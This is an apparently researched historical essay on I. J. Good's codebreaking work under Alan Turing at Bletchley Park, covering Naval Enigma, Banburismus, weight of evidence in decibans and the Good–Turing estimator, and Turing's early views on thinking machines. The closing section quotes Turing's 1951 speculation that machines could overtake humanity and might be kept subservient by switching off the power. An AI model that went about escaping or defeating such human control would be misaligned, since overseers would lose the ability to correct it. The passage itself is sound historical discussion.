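# I. J. Good and Alan Turing: their wartime work and Turing's influence on Good's ideas of thinking machines

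## Good's work under Turing in Hut 8, and how it became known

Irving John Good (1916–2009), known as Jack, was a British mathematician and statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War. Turing (1912–1954) was a logician who had described, in a 1936 paper, a "universal" machine that could carry out any calculation for which someone could write down the rules. Computer scientists count him among the founders of their subject. In 1965 Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person would be able to design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He and Turing had talked about chess-playing machines and machine intelligence at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, so some of this argument may have come from Turing. Good is the main source on their dealings, but official secrecy kept him from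 discussing them for about thirty years.

### Naval Enigma and the Bombe

The Enigma was a portable cipher machine that resembled an old typewriter. Copeland explains in *Enigma* that pressing a key sent current through a plugboard, which swapped pairs of letters, then through three rotating wheels and back again to light up a letter on a lampboard. The right-hand wheel moved one step with every keystroke and occasionally turned its neighbour, so the substitution changed from letter to letter. Anyone with an identical machine and the same settings could type in the cipher text and read off the original. An enemy who had captured a machine still needed the day's settings: the choice and order of the wheels, the position of the lettered ring on each, and the pairs of letters joined by the plugboard. The plugboard alone allowed about 150 million million arrangements.

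The British countered this with the Bombe, an electromechanical machine that tested possible settings. Turing designed its logic in 1939, the engineer Harold Keen turned the design into hardware, and Gordon Welchman, who ran the section working on German army and air force messages, added an important improvement. The Bombe needed a crib, a guess at the German text behind a stretch of cipher, such as the stock opening of a weather report. Suppose the guess put a plain E opposite a cipher A at the second letter of a message and again at the fifth. The codebreakers didn't yet know which letter the plugboard had paired with E, but that letter had to come back as itself after passing through one copy of the wheels set for the second letter and another copy set for the fifth. The Bombe joined copies of the wheels into such loops, ran them through their positions and stopped where all the loops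 closed. Staff then checked each stop by hand. The first Bombe went into service at Bletchley in the spring of 1940.

The Bombe was not enough to break the German Navy's version of Enigma. Army and air force operators picked three wheels from a box of five, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible orders. Naval operators picked from eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336. A Bombe took about twenty minutes to test one order, so a single machine would have needed some 112 hours to test them all, as Zabell (2023) points out in *The Secret Life of I. J. Good*, and a wrong crib meant starting again. The navy also hid the starting position of the wheels for each message more carefully. Its operators chose a three-letter group from a book and disguised it with a table that replaced letters in pairs, a system the British did not know at first. According to Codes and Ciphers' *Bigrams, Trigrams and Naval Enigma*,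 only two people in 1939 thought that anyone could break Naval Enigma. Frank Birch, the head of the German Naval Section, thought so because the job had to be done, and Turing thought so because it would be so interesting. Turing later gave another reason, that he could "have it all to myself".

Within a few months Turing had worked out how the navy disguised its starting positions and devised Banburismus, a statistical hand method for identifying the right-hand wheel. When the method succeeded, it left 7 × 6 = 42 wheel orders to test, about fourteen hours' work for one Bombe. Hut 8, the section for Naval Enigma, opened in January 1940 with Turing, Peter Twinn and two clerical assistants. The method became practical after March 1941, when the British captured a set of keys from a German trawler, the *Krebs*, which allowed Hut 8 to reconstruct the letter-pair tables. By that summer the section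 was reading some messages within days, sometimes sooner, and the Admiralty could steer convoys away from U-boats.

### Good's war

Good had no training in statistics. He took a first in mathematics at Jesus College, Cambridge, in 1938, won a Smith's Prize in 1940 and finished a doctorate on notions of fractional dimension in 1941 (Cox 2013, *Good, Irving John*). His supervisors, G. H. Hardy and A. S. Besicovitch, were pure mathematicians. Good was also the 1939 Cambridgeshire chess champion, and he knew Hugh Alexander through chess. Alexander, twice British champion, was working in Hut 8 by 1941.

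*A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996) includes Good's account of his recruitment. He was on a reserve list of mathematicians and scientists whom the government kept out of the army, and he had two offers of war work at once. One, he later learned, was radar. The other seemed to involve German ciphers, which he thought more romantic, and Alexander was on the panel that interviewed him for it. A week or two before starting, Good met another chess master, Stuart Milner-Barry, at a match and asked him whether he was working on German ciphers. Milner-Barry replied, "No, my address is Room 47, Foreign Office," but Good soon found him working on them at Bletchley. Good reported to Bletchley on 27 May 1941, the day the Royal Navy sank the battleship *Bismarck*. Alexander met him at the station and told him straight away that they were beginning to break the naval cipher.

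Good's relations with Turing began badly. On his first night shift, Good lay down on the floor of the hut. Turing thought he was ill, was cross to hear that he was only tired, and would not speak to him for days. The story comes from Hugh Sebag-Montefiore's history of the Enigma, and later writers disagree about how it ended. The Guardian's 2009 obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*, says the two made peace once Good had shown how to speed up a laborious trial-and-error procedure. The Independent's *Jack Good*, from the same year, identifies the improvement as his simpler way of writing the scores in Banburismus. According to Sebag-Montefiore, Turing came round only after Good noticed a bias in the dummy letters that German operators added to their message settings. Good had both ideas, so the accounts differ only on which one won Turing over.

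Good served under Turing for a shorter time than the obituaries imply. The Guardian gives nearly two years, but Good told Banks that Turing left after about a year to work on the encipherment of speech, and that Alexander then became head of the section. Alexander may have been running it earlier, since a Bletchley Park biographical note says he transferred to Hut 8 in March 1941 and was acting as head soon afterwards. By Good's own figures, he spent more than half of his time in Hut 8 under Alexander. He continued to visit Turing, who had kept his room at the Crown Inn, three miles away, to play the board game Go. Turing had taught him the game, and Good eventually became strong enough to give him a six-stone handicap.

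In 1943 new and more powerful Bombes made Banburismus unnecessary, and Hut 8 gave it up that September. Good moved to the section of Max Newman, a Cambridge mathematician, which was attacking the teleprinter cipher that carried the German army's strategic messages. He and Donald Michie were Newman's first two cryptanalytic assistants. The section came to rely on Colossus, an electronic machine with about 2,500 valves that compiled statistics on cipher text at very high speed. The Guardian reported that Good also worked closely with Turing on Colossus, but the evidence for that is thin. Michie wrote in 1972 that Turing was in touch with the work on the electronic machines but had no direct part in their design. Tom Flowers, the engineer who built Colossus, remembered more loosely that "Turing and others" had supplied the requirements for the machines he worked on. Both statements are in Randell's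 *On Alan Turing and the Origins of Digital Computers*, a paper of the early 1970s.

### What Good contributed

The attack on Naval Enigma was already running when Good arrived, and Zabell rules out any part for him in founding it, but Good made it faster. In his classified 1945 history of the section, Alexander credited Good with "a considerable amount of the most valuable statistical work done in the hut". He also singled out Good's use of punched-card machinery, during his last months there, to break into a day's doubly enciphered officers' messages with more than twenty possible set-ups to choose from. Alexander thought this technically interesting but not very important. He wrote that "if anyone was indispensable to Hut 8 it was Turing".

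Later writers described Good as something like Turing's chief statistician. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* calls him "main statistician" under Turing, Alexander and Newman in turn, Banks used almost the same words, and The Guardian called him "principal statistician". Alexander's sentence contains no such title. It gives Good a large share in a kind of work that Turing had begun and for which Turing had devised the scoring system, so "main statistician" fits only if Turing himself is not counted. The label is more plausible for Newman's section, but harder to test, because Good, Michie and a third colleague seldom recorded whose idea was whose in their 1945 report of more than 500 pages on the section's methods. Zabell thinks it likely that many of the more advanced statistical ideas were Good's.

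The dates count against accounts that Good and Turing designed computers together at Manchester University after the war. The Independent says Good joined Turing and Newman there to create the first computer with an internally stored program, and The Guardian dates Newman's invitation to 1947. But Cox, Zabell and the IEEE Computer Society agree that Good was a lecturer at Manchester from 1945 to 1948. Turing went to the National Physical Laboratory, near London, in 1945 to design a different computer, the ACE, and came to Manchester only in 1948. Good told Banks that Newman hired Turing after Good had left. The engineer F. C. Williams, in a letter that Randell prints, recalled that the first Manchester machine already existed when Turing made his main contribution to it, a scheme for getting data in and out on paper tape.

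Good made only modest claims about his own part in the project. He wrote about ninety pages of notes and proposed that users should be able to rebuild the machine's elementary instructions to suit a particular program, but his colleagues ignored the idea. He and Turing stayed in touch over statistics, and Turing read and commented on the 1946 draft of Good's book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950).

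### Thirty years of silence

Bletchley's staff had strict orders never to discuss their work. They told people that they had been in the Foreign Office, and Turing's mother knew little more than that when she published a biography of her son in 1959. Good had another reason for discretion, because he returned to secret work in 1948 and spent eleven years at GCHQ, Bletchley's peacetime successor. His silence hurt him professionally. He had become a leading advocate of Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence can raise or lower, and critics often objected that such methods had no practical use. Zabell was present in 1971 when someone in a conference audience asked Good a hostile question of this sort, and Good could not cite the work on Naval Enigma in reply.

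Good revealed a little about his actual wartime work before 1976, although Zabell describes him as entirely silent about it until then. In a 1970 article on the social effects of computers, Good listed a classified British "cryptanalytic" machine of 1943, with its valves, paper tape and clock, and named Newman, Michie, Flowers and himself in connection with it. The historian Ceruzzi (2022) calls this the first public discussion of Colossus. Michie had already mentioned in print in 1968 that he had worked at Bletchley on prototypes of the electronic computer, but Good was the first to give details. Good also wrote to Randell in 1972 that Turing had anticipated, in classified work, several statistical techniques usually credited to other people. The passages Randell quotes from the article and the letter do not mention Enigma.

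The British government relaxed its ban in 1974, a year after a French general, Gustave Bertrand, published an account of how Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma. Good remained cautious. On 28 April 1976 he lectured at the National Physical Laboratory on early computers at Bletchley, and the Cabinet Office cleared the text that June. He talked about machines and colleagues, especially Turing, and explained that nobody had told him he could refer to the cryptanalytic techniques. In 1979, in the journal *Biometrika*, he listed Turing's unpublished statistical ideas and named Banburismus without explaining what it was. Zabell recognised in the seemingly jumbled list the successive steps of the attack on Enigma.

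Good's commentary for Turing's collected works appeared in 1992. It gave some background on the machine and traced seventeen of Good's own papers back to Turing's wartime results. His chapter "Enigma and Fish" appeared in 1993 in a volume of memoirs by Bletchley veterans. Banks recorded his interview with Good that December and published it in 1996. Good did not reveal until 2000 that Hut 8 had used the Good–Turing estimator, a formula for the probability of rare items that he had published in 1953, against Naval Enigma. His last account, of his move from Hut 8 to Newman's section, appeared in 2006. Good had reason to be cautious, because Welchman had lost his security clearance in the United States, where he then lived, after publishing a book about his own Bletchley work in 1982 without submitting it for review.

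### Good as a witness

Good admired Turing's mind but was less impressed by his management. He told Banks that Turing "thought deeply rather than quickly" and that Turing rated his own IQ as only about average for a Cambridge undergraduate. Turing liked to do things from scratch. He gathered and cooked wild mushrooms, having learned to tell which were poisonous, and Good understood that he had rewired his own house. Good thought this habit harmed Turing when he worked with computers, because he wanted to be both the engineer and the programmer but had to share the work. Turing was not a bossy chief, but he disliked administration and was not very good at it, and Good considered it "probably just as well" that Alexander took over. Bletchley Park supports Good's view, giving the need for better administration as one reason for Alexander's transfer to Hut 8.

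Good's claims about Turing's importance to the war varied in strength. Cox remembers that in lectures Good would often follow Turing's name with a remark like "who won the war". In The Independent's more guarded version, Good would not go so far as to say that Turing's work had won the war, but he thought that Britain might have lost without it.

Good's memory for dates and figures was poor. He first dated his move to Newman's section to October 1943, but in 1993 and 2006 he gave April. Alexander, who was head of Hut 8 at the time and wrote about two years later, gives September, and Zabell rightly prefers that date. In the 1970 article Good got Flowers's initials wrong and gave Colossus a pulse rate of 100,000 a second, where Michie put it at 5,000. There were also things Good had never known, because staff learned only what their own jobs required. It was some time before he dared to ask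 Turing how the British had discovered the wiring of the Enigma's wheels. Turing replied, "Well, I suppose the Poles," but Good knew nothing then of what the Poles had done.

Good could also underrate himself. In his 1993 chapter he wrote that his discovery about the dummy letters had not been very important. Joan Murray, who had worked with him in Hut 8 as Joan Clarke, wrote to him that September that it was "more valuable than you said". The older way of identifying the day's table had soon become unsatisfactory, and his had replaced it as the regular method. Good published her correction in 2000.

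Private conversations are harder to check. Good told Banks that he remembered "with great clarity" standing beside a table in the statistician George Barnard's home during the war and telling Barnard about one of Turing's methods for deciding between two hypotheses. Barnard had forgotten the whole discussion. Turing died in 1954, 22 years before Good began to give his account in public, so he could not confirm or correct it.

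## The statistical methods Good learned from Turing and extended

Good learned statistics in Hut 8 from the way Turing scored guesses about the day's Enigma settings. In *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (1979), Good described himself as Turing's "main statistical assistant in 1941". Turing gave his own account in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime introduction for newcomers. GCHQ released it in 2012, and the typeset edition appeared in 2015. One of its examples gives Hitler's age as 52, so Turing probably wrote it between April 1941 and April 1942, around Good's first year in Hut 8.

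### Weighing evidence in decibans

Turing explains the method with a man who has died of an unknown cause. Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure, that two-thirds of these men die in bed, and that only a quarter of other men do. (Turing added that his facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".) The odds on heart failure start at 1 to 4. The news that this man died in bed multiplies them by 2/3 ÷ 1/4, or 8/3, and they become 2 to 3. The multiplier is the Bayes factor, which Turing called simply the "factor":

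Bayes factor = probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false

final odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

A codebreaker usually has many pieces of evidence. He can multiply their factors together, provided that the pieces are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Turing replaced the multiplication with addition by taking logarithms. The logarithm of the Bayes factor is the weight of evidence, and his unit for it was the deciban:

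weight of evidence in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by 10, and one deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. Turing gives the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The man's dying in bed adds 4.3 decibans in favour of heart failure, his father's death from it adds 3.8, and his having a bedroom on the ground floor adds 10, which makes 18.1. Prior odds of 1 to 4 count as −6, so the total is 12.1 decibans, or about 16 to 1 in favour. Good thought that a deciban or half-deciban was about the smallest change in the evidence that a person could feel, and he hoped that doctors and lawyers would one day reason in decibans.

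The prior odds often had to come from judgement. Turing imagines three messages in an unfamiliar cipher, each with V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. He puts the chance that the cipher has a rule fixing these letters at about 1 in 5,000,000, largely by guesswork, and finds that the three coincidences raise the odds to about 60 to 1 in favour. He warns that the argument is "to some extent fallacious", because it allows for only two explanations, a fixed rule or pure chance, and the codebreaker may not have thought of the right one. R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, two of the most influential statisticians of the period, opposed Bayesian methods, and critics of these methods commonly objected to guessed priors like Turing's.

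A codebreaker who keeps a running total of the evidence can stop as soon as he has enough. He accepts the hypothesis when the total passes an upper threshold, rejects it when the total falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps collecting evidence. Statisticians call this sequential analysis. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors* (1965), Good credited Turing with the idea and with a way of estimating in advance how many observations a decision would need. He added that Turing had not worked out the underlying theory of random walks, and that Abraham Wald, who found the method independently some years later, took that theory much further. This account again rests on Good's testimony, but he gave it in the internal journal of the US National Security Agency, eleven years before he could discuss Bletchley in public. Barnard was a third inventor of the method. When Good described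 it to him in the wartime conversation that Barnard later forgot, Barnard replied that he was already using much the same thing at the Ministry of Supply to choose between batches of manufactured goods.

### Banburismus

Hut 8 used this scoring in Banburismus, which reduced the 336 possible wheel orders by identifying the right-hand wheel. The method exploited a mistake in the machine's design. Each wheel turned its left-hand neighbour when it reached a particular letter, and the Germans, presumably for security, had given the first five wheels different letters: Q, E, V, J and Z. As Sale explains in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, if the codebreakers could show that no turnover had happened in a certain stretch of the alphabet, they could rule out the wheels that would have turned there.

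To find such stretches, Hut 8 looked for messages in depth, meaning messages that the machine had enciphered while passing through the same settings. Each operator chose a three-letter group and typed it with the machine at a position that the whole network shared that day. The three letters that lit up became the starting position for his message. Once Hut 8 knew the day's letter-pair table, it could read the group the operator had chosen, but it did not know the shared position. It could still learn how two starting positions were related by comparing their groups. Codes and Ciphers gives the example of RWC and RWL. Because the first two letters agree, the left and middle wheels started both messages in the same place, and only the right-hand wheel started differently, by an unknown number of steps.

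Clerks punched each message into a long sheet printed in Banbury, which gave the method its name. They slid one sheet along another, up to 25 places each way, and counted the matching letters at each of the fifty alignments. At the correct alignment, the machine had applied the same substitution to both letters in every column, so the cipher letters matched wherever the German letters did. Because some letters are much more common than others in German, about 1 pair in 17 matched at the correct alignment in naval messages, compared with 1 in 26 at a wrong one. The American cryptologist William Friedman had published the idea behind this test in 1922, but Good believed Turing had discovered it independently.

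Each correct alignment gave the distance between two starting letters. If the second message fitted five places into the first, the right-hand wheel had started at letters five apart, such as A and F or B and G. The staff linked these distances into chains and tried each chain at every position in the alphabet. The Enigma could not encipher a letter as itself, and if A became Q, then Q became A. The staff struck out any position that broke either rule.

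The staff could then identify the right-hand wheel from the starting letters. Suppose one message started with the right-hand wheel at A and another with it at H, and the two fell into depth once the first had run for seven letters. This meant the middle wheel had not moved while the right-hand wheel went from A to H. Wheel 2 would have turned the middle wheel at E, so wheel 2 was not on the right. With enough pairs, the staff could eliminate every wheel but one, leaving 42 wheel orders to test on the Bombe. This test could not distinguish between wheels 6, 7 and 8, because all three turned their neighbours at both M and Z. If one of them was on the right, 3 × 42 = 126 orders remained.

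The procedure depended on recognising the correct alignment, and counting matches was often not enough to do this. A match is 26/17 times as likely in depth as by chance, so it scores about +1.85 decibans, while a non-match is slightly less likely in depth and scores about −0.09. Suppose two messages overlap by 150 letters and match in 12 places, where chance would give about six matches and depth about nine. The 12 matches add 22.1 decibans and the 138 non-matches subtract 12.8, leaving about +9.3, which is a factor of 8.5. Only one of the fifty alignments is normally correct, so the prior odds are about 1 to 50. The evidence raises them to about 1 to 6, so the alignment is still probably wrong despite its unusually high count.

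The example is also a lucky one, because a correct alignment of 150 letters scores only about 3 decibans on average by this method, and it takes 17 to bring odds of 1 to 50 up to evens. Turing got much more evidence from the same messages by scoring runs of matching letters. Two messages in depth sometimes have the same word in the same place, and their cipher texts then match for several letters in a row. If letters were independent, three matches in a row at a given place would occur in depth only once in 17³ = 4,913 trials. German produces such runs far more often because of common words and sequences like EINS ("one").

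Turing's *Paper on Statistics of Repetitions* (2015), another wartime document, shows how he turned this into a score. He proposed writing some fifty decoded messages end to end around a circle and comparing the circle with itself in every position, to learn how often runs of each length occur in ordinary text. Punched-card machines could do the sorting. Apart from a tiny correction, his rule was

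log(final odds) = log(prior odds) + Σ μ(r)k(r) − νL

where k(r) is the number of runs of exactly r matching letters, μ(r) is the score for one such run, L is the length of the overlap and ν is a small penalty for each letter of it. Turing thought that an eight-letter run was practically certain to be right.

He also estimated how well Banburismus would work before the section relied on it. He showed that if the scores of correct alignments were normally distributed, their standard deviation in decibans would be about three times the square root of their average. An average of 16 would therefore give a standard deviation of about 12, and roughly one correct alignment in six would score below 4. Good called the variation in Banburismus "disconcertingly large".

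### Good's improvements

When Good arrived, the staff were writing scores in decibans to one decimal place. He first thought of dropping the decimal point, then of using half-decibans rounded to the nearest whole number. On that scale a single match is worth 4 instead of 1.8, and most scores are single digits, which are quick to write and add. Good calculated that the rounding would lose little evidence on average. He told Banks that the change "must have saved half the time" spent on Banburismus. No independent measurement supports that figure, but the section certainly adopted the unit. The scoring tables in Turing's introductory paper are in half-decibans, which also suggests that he wrote it after Good arrived.

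The unit was still in daily use two years later, when A. H. Clifford, an American naval officer at Bletchley, described the procedure for the US Navy in *Home Waters Enigma* (1943). He worked through two pairs of messages from 28 May 1943 that each shared a run of four letters. After adjustments for the position of the run and the kind of message, the pairs scored 57 and 29 half-decibans. Clifford subtracted 27 for prior odds of about 1 in 26, which left the first pair about 30 to 1 in favour and the second slightly better than evens. Alexander jokingly called Good's refinement of the scoring for such runs "ROMSing", from "the Resources of Modern Science".

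Clifford also compared two rival reconstructions of the day's alphabet, leaving out one strong match to make the scores closer. The scores were +146 and −370 half-decibans, which made the first some 10²⁵ times more probable than the second. The right-hand wheel was wheel 3. A similar comparison for the middle wheel left only wheels 2 and 5, so 2 × 6 = 12 wheel orders remained. He reported that on a typical day the Bombes found the correct setting by about four in the morning.

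Good's discovery about the dummy letters gave Hut 8 a quicker way to identify the day's letter-pair table. There were nine tables, and Banburismus could not start until Hut 8 knew which one was in use. In Zabell's example, an operator took two three-letter groups, LQR and CPY, and added two "haphazard" dummy letters, G and O, to make the rows GLQR and CPYO. He then used the day's table to replace each vertical pair (GC, LP, QY and RO). People are bad at choosing letters at random, and the operators had favourites. Those favourites showed up when Hut 8 decoded the pairs with the correct table, while a wrong table scattered them. Good noticed on a night shift that about twenty messages were enough to tell which table was in use.

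Good took the deciban with him when he moved to Newman's section in 1943, where using it corrected an error. To set two of the wheels of the teleprinter cipher machine, the staff had to choose among 41 × 31 = 1,271 positions. Sometimes one scored four standard deviations above the average. A wrong position scores that high about once in 30,000 trials, so they divided 30,000 by 1,271 and took the odds to be about 23 to 1 in favour. This ignored how often the right position would score that high. Good and his colleagues put the true odds nearer 3 to 1 in their 1945 report. Zabell simulated a typical case a thousand times and got an average of 2.97.

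### The Good–Turing estimator

Before Good's discovery, Hut 8 had identified the day's table from the three-letter groups themselves. Operators did not choose the groups evenly either, and tended to take them from the tops of pages. The staff could decode the day's groups with each of the nine tables and see which table produced the popular ones. But there were 26³ = 17,576 possible groups, and most had turned up rarely or never. The obvious estimate of a group's probability, its share of the sample, would give zero to every group not yet seen.

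Turing's solution was to look at how many groups had appeared once, how many twice and so on. If a sample contains N observations and n(r) different items have each appeared exactly r times, he estimated the probability of any one of those items as

(r + 1)/N × n(r + 1)/n(r)

If a sample of 1,000 contains 400 items seen once and 120 seen twice, the obvious estimate of the probability of an item seen once is 1/1,000, or 0.001. Turing's estimate is 2/1,000 × 120/400 = 0.0006. The 400 items seen once then have a combined probability of 0.24 instead of 0.4. Some of the difference goes to the unseen items, which have an estimated combined probability of n(1)/N = 400/1,000 = 0.4.

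These estimates can be explained by taking one observation out of the sample at random. The chance that its item appeared only once, and so is new to the rest of the sample, is 400 in 1,000. The next observation should therefore be new about 40 per cent of the time. The chance that the removed item appeared twice, and so appears once in what remains, is 240 in 1,000. Dividing that probability of 0.24 equally among the 400 items seen once gives 0.0006 each.

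The formula at the centre of Good's 1953 paper in *Biometrika* is Turing's, and Good published it with Turing's permission. He wrote that "a very large part of the credit" for the paper belonged to Turing. Good made the formula usable by first smoothing the counts n(r), which are irregular in real samples. Without smoothing, if no item happens to appear seven times, the formula gives every item seen six times a probability of zero. He also extended the theory and applied it to a range of data. He told Banks that he himself had deduced the rule for the chance of meeting a new word, and recommended it to dictionary makers and language teachers who want to know how large a vocabulary covers, say, 98 per cent of running text. In 1956 he and George Toulmin, who also worked at GCHQ, estimated how many new species a larger sample would reveal. Good did not mention codebreaking in the 1953 paper,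 and the journal left out his GCHQ affiliation, contrary to its usual practice.

The estimator's original purpose had ended long before then. Operators crossed out each group in their books after using it, so the popular groups ran out and Turing's test became less and less effective. Good's test on the haphazard letters did not have this weakness.

### What Good already knew, and his 1950 book

Good acquired his Bayesian practice from Turing, but his Bayesian philosophy had begun earlier. When Banks asked him whether he had become a Bayesian in Hut 8 or was already inclined that way, Good answered that he had already read John Maynard Keynes on probability and had been reading some of Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge geophysicist who was the leading defender of Bayesian methods. Zabell writes that Good acquired his lifelong Bayesian philosophy from Turing, but also notes the earlier influences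 of Keynes, Jeffreys and the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which he calls more mathematical and philosophical than practical.

Because of this reading, Good recognised what Turing was doing. One morning he asked Turing, "Isn't this really Bayes' theorem?" and Turing replied, "I suppose so." Turing had not mentioned Bayes to him before. In the introductory paper Turing writes of "the factor principle (or Bayes' Theorem)". Good's question may have influenced the words in brackets, but there is no way of telling which came first.

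The mathematics was not new either. Jeffreys and Dorothy Wrinch had already published the rule for updating odds, though without calling them odds. Turing also did not know that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used the logarithm of the Bayes factor in 1878 and called it weight of evidence. Good thought that Turing had probably found the updating rule independently. He also thought that Jeffreys had obscured the rule in his 1939 book by nearly always setting the prior odds at evens, which made the Bayes factor and the final odds equal. Turing kept the two separate and gave the factor a name and a unit, and his staff could then add up thousands of scores.

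Good's 1965 list of fourteen theorems gives a rough count of who contributed what to the theory. Good credits eight to Turing and four to himself, one of which another statistician found independently. Good's are mostly generalisations. Turing, for example, had considered a hypothesis that might be true in either of two ways, only one of which would leave a trace in the evidence. This problem arose in Hut 8 because the Germans sent dummy messages that were mostly strings of consonants, and Clifford used lower scores for pairs of messages that might include a dummy. If the trace is present with probability p, and the factor would then be f, the overall factor is pf + 1 − p. With f = 8.5 and p = 0.8, the overall factor is 7. Good extended the rule to any number of possibilities by averaging the separate factors, weighted by their probabilities.

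He included that theorem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. In the preface he thanked Turing, Newman and Michie for "numerous suggestions" on the draft. One chapter is about weight of evidence. Good credited Turing with the unit but could not explain where its name came from, so he wrote that Turing had suggested borrowing bels and decibels from acoustics and electrical engineering. Cambridge University Press rejected the book. Good did not know who had refereed it, but a colleague had seen the manuscript on Jeffreys's desk. He set it aside for several months until Michie persuaded him to send it to another publisher, Charles Griffin, which published it in 1950. Good could discuss sequential analysis openly because Wald and Barnard had already published on it, and he ended that discussion by remarking that the technique was "clearly not restricted to the quality control of goods".

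## What Turing said about thinking machines, and what Good heard from him

Good left one sentence about his wartime conversations with Turing on thinking machines. When Banks asked him in December 1993 about social life at Bletchley, Good mentioned chess, Go and intellectual discussions with Turing and the algebraist David Rees. As an example, he said that he and Turing had discussed "the possibility of machine intelligence and automatic chess". Good was 77, and Banks did not ask what either man had thought. Good did say that he played Go using a habit from chess. He followed each move through the opponent's possible replies and judged the positions they led to, and he thought this gave him an advantage over Turing. Chess programs later worked in much the same way.

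### What survives of the conversations

Donald Michie remembered more, also about fifty years later. In interviews in 1995 and 1998, he said that Turing often talked during the war about machines that would solve problems by searching through possible solutions, guided by rules of thumb. Turing also circulated a typewritten paper on machine intelligence among some colleagues. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) calls it "undoubtedly the earliest paper in the field", but it is lost, and there is no evidence that Good read it. Copeland thinks that the Bombe probably influenced Turing's ideas, because it too worked by searching. Turing's earliest surviving statement on machine intelligence is in his 1945 design for the ACE, where he wrote that a machine might show intelligence if its users accepted occasional serious mistakes, and that it could then probably play very good chess.

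The first written record of Good and Turing discussing such subjects is a set of six letters from the summer of 1948. Good kept the originals and in 1979 supplied photocopies, which are now at King's College, Cambridge. In his letter of 25 July he asked Turing how many neurons there are in the brain. Turing replied that he had repeatedly looked for the number in books on neurology without success. He estimated between 300 million and 3,000 million from a diagram in a physiology textbook, and noted that physiologists' answers ranged from 10⁷ to 10¹¹. Good stayed interested in the question, and in a lecture ten years later he put the number for the whole brain at about 10¹⁰.

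In a letter of 18 September, Turing told Good that he was about to write down the chess machine he had designed with the economist David Champernowne, so that it could play the "Shaun-Michie machine". Both were "paper machines", sets of rules that a person worked through by hand. ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* identifies them as Turochamp and its rival Machiavelli, which Michie and Shaun Wylie designed. Turing later started to program both for the Manchester computer but never finished. In 1952 he played a game by Turochamp's rules against a colleague, Alick Glennie, and lost in 29 moves. Turing also wrote in the letter about thinking in analogies, which he believed the brain's limitations forced it to do.

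The two men also met at scientific gatherings. Both belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club for people interested in cybernetics. The neurologist John Bates founded it, and the Centre for Scientific Archives' account of his papers dates it from 1949 to 1958. In September 1950 both took part in a London conference on information theory. Turing was not a scheduled speaker but made two long contributions on machine intelligence, according to Alan Turing Home Page's *Turing Sources*. A psychiatrist, Eliot Slater, gave a paper on chess computers, and the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer* includes a proposal, probably Good's, for managing the machine's time. The program would examine only moves above a certain threshold of forcefulness, and would raise the threshold when it was short of time. "A really clever machine" would also track its opponent's clock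 and play faster when the opponent was short of time.

These records are good evidence that Turing and Good exchanged ideas about brains and chess programs from 1948 on, but no evidence that they discussed machines overtaking people. The archivists' summaries of the letters don't mention that subject, and the only sources for the wartime talks are Good's and Michie's memories.

### The child machine and the atomic pile

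Turing made his fullest public case for thinking machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the philosophical journal *Mind* published in October 1950. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He answered objections in much of the paper, and in the last part he discussed how to build a machine that could play the game well.

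Turing thought it might be easier to imitate a child's mind than an adult's, and then to educate it. The machine would need to become less likely to repeat what it had just been doing after a punishment, and more likely to after a reward. Turing thought a pupil taught only in this way would learn very slowly, so the machine should also be able to take instructions in some symbolic language. He had tried teaching one such machine, but admitted that his methods were too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

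Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. He compared the search for one to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped the search would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it.

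Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile when answering the objection, from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. A neutron entering a pile of uranium sets off a disturbance that dies away if the pile is small but keeps growing if the pile is above a critical size. Turing suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", because an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in return, while a few are "super-critical" and may turn one idea into a whole theory. If each idea leads on average to k more, one idea produces an average total of 1 + k + k² + … ideas, counting itself. This total is 2 if k is 0.5 and 10 if k is 0.9, and it has no limit if k is 1 or more. Turing asked whether a machine could be super-critical and did not claim to know.

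Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, takes the comparison further. In *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, he says Turing envisaged that machine intelligence "could take off" at a critical mass. But in Turing's example, the number of ideas in one mind multiplies without making the mind or the machine more capable.

Turing used the name "heads in the sand" for the objection that thinking machines were too dreadful to believe in. He attributed it to the wish to think of humanity as superior to the rest of creation, and expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and wrote that consolation would be more appropriate, which people might perhaps seek in the transmigration of souls.

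### The two talks of 1951

Turing said more about the consequences in a radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951* confirms the date. Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster, wrote it immediately after listening. He was most struck by Turing's remark that programming a machine to think would be very like teaching.

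"If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," Turing said, and he asked where that would leave people. They might keep the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then the species would feel "greatly humbled". He said pigs or rats might also overtake humanity in theory, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He called it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a fair reason for anxiety. He declined to offer the usual comfort that some human characteristic would always be beyond a machine.

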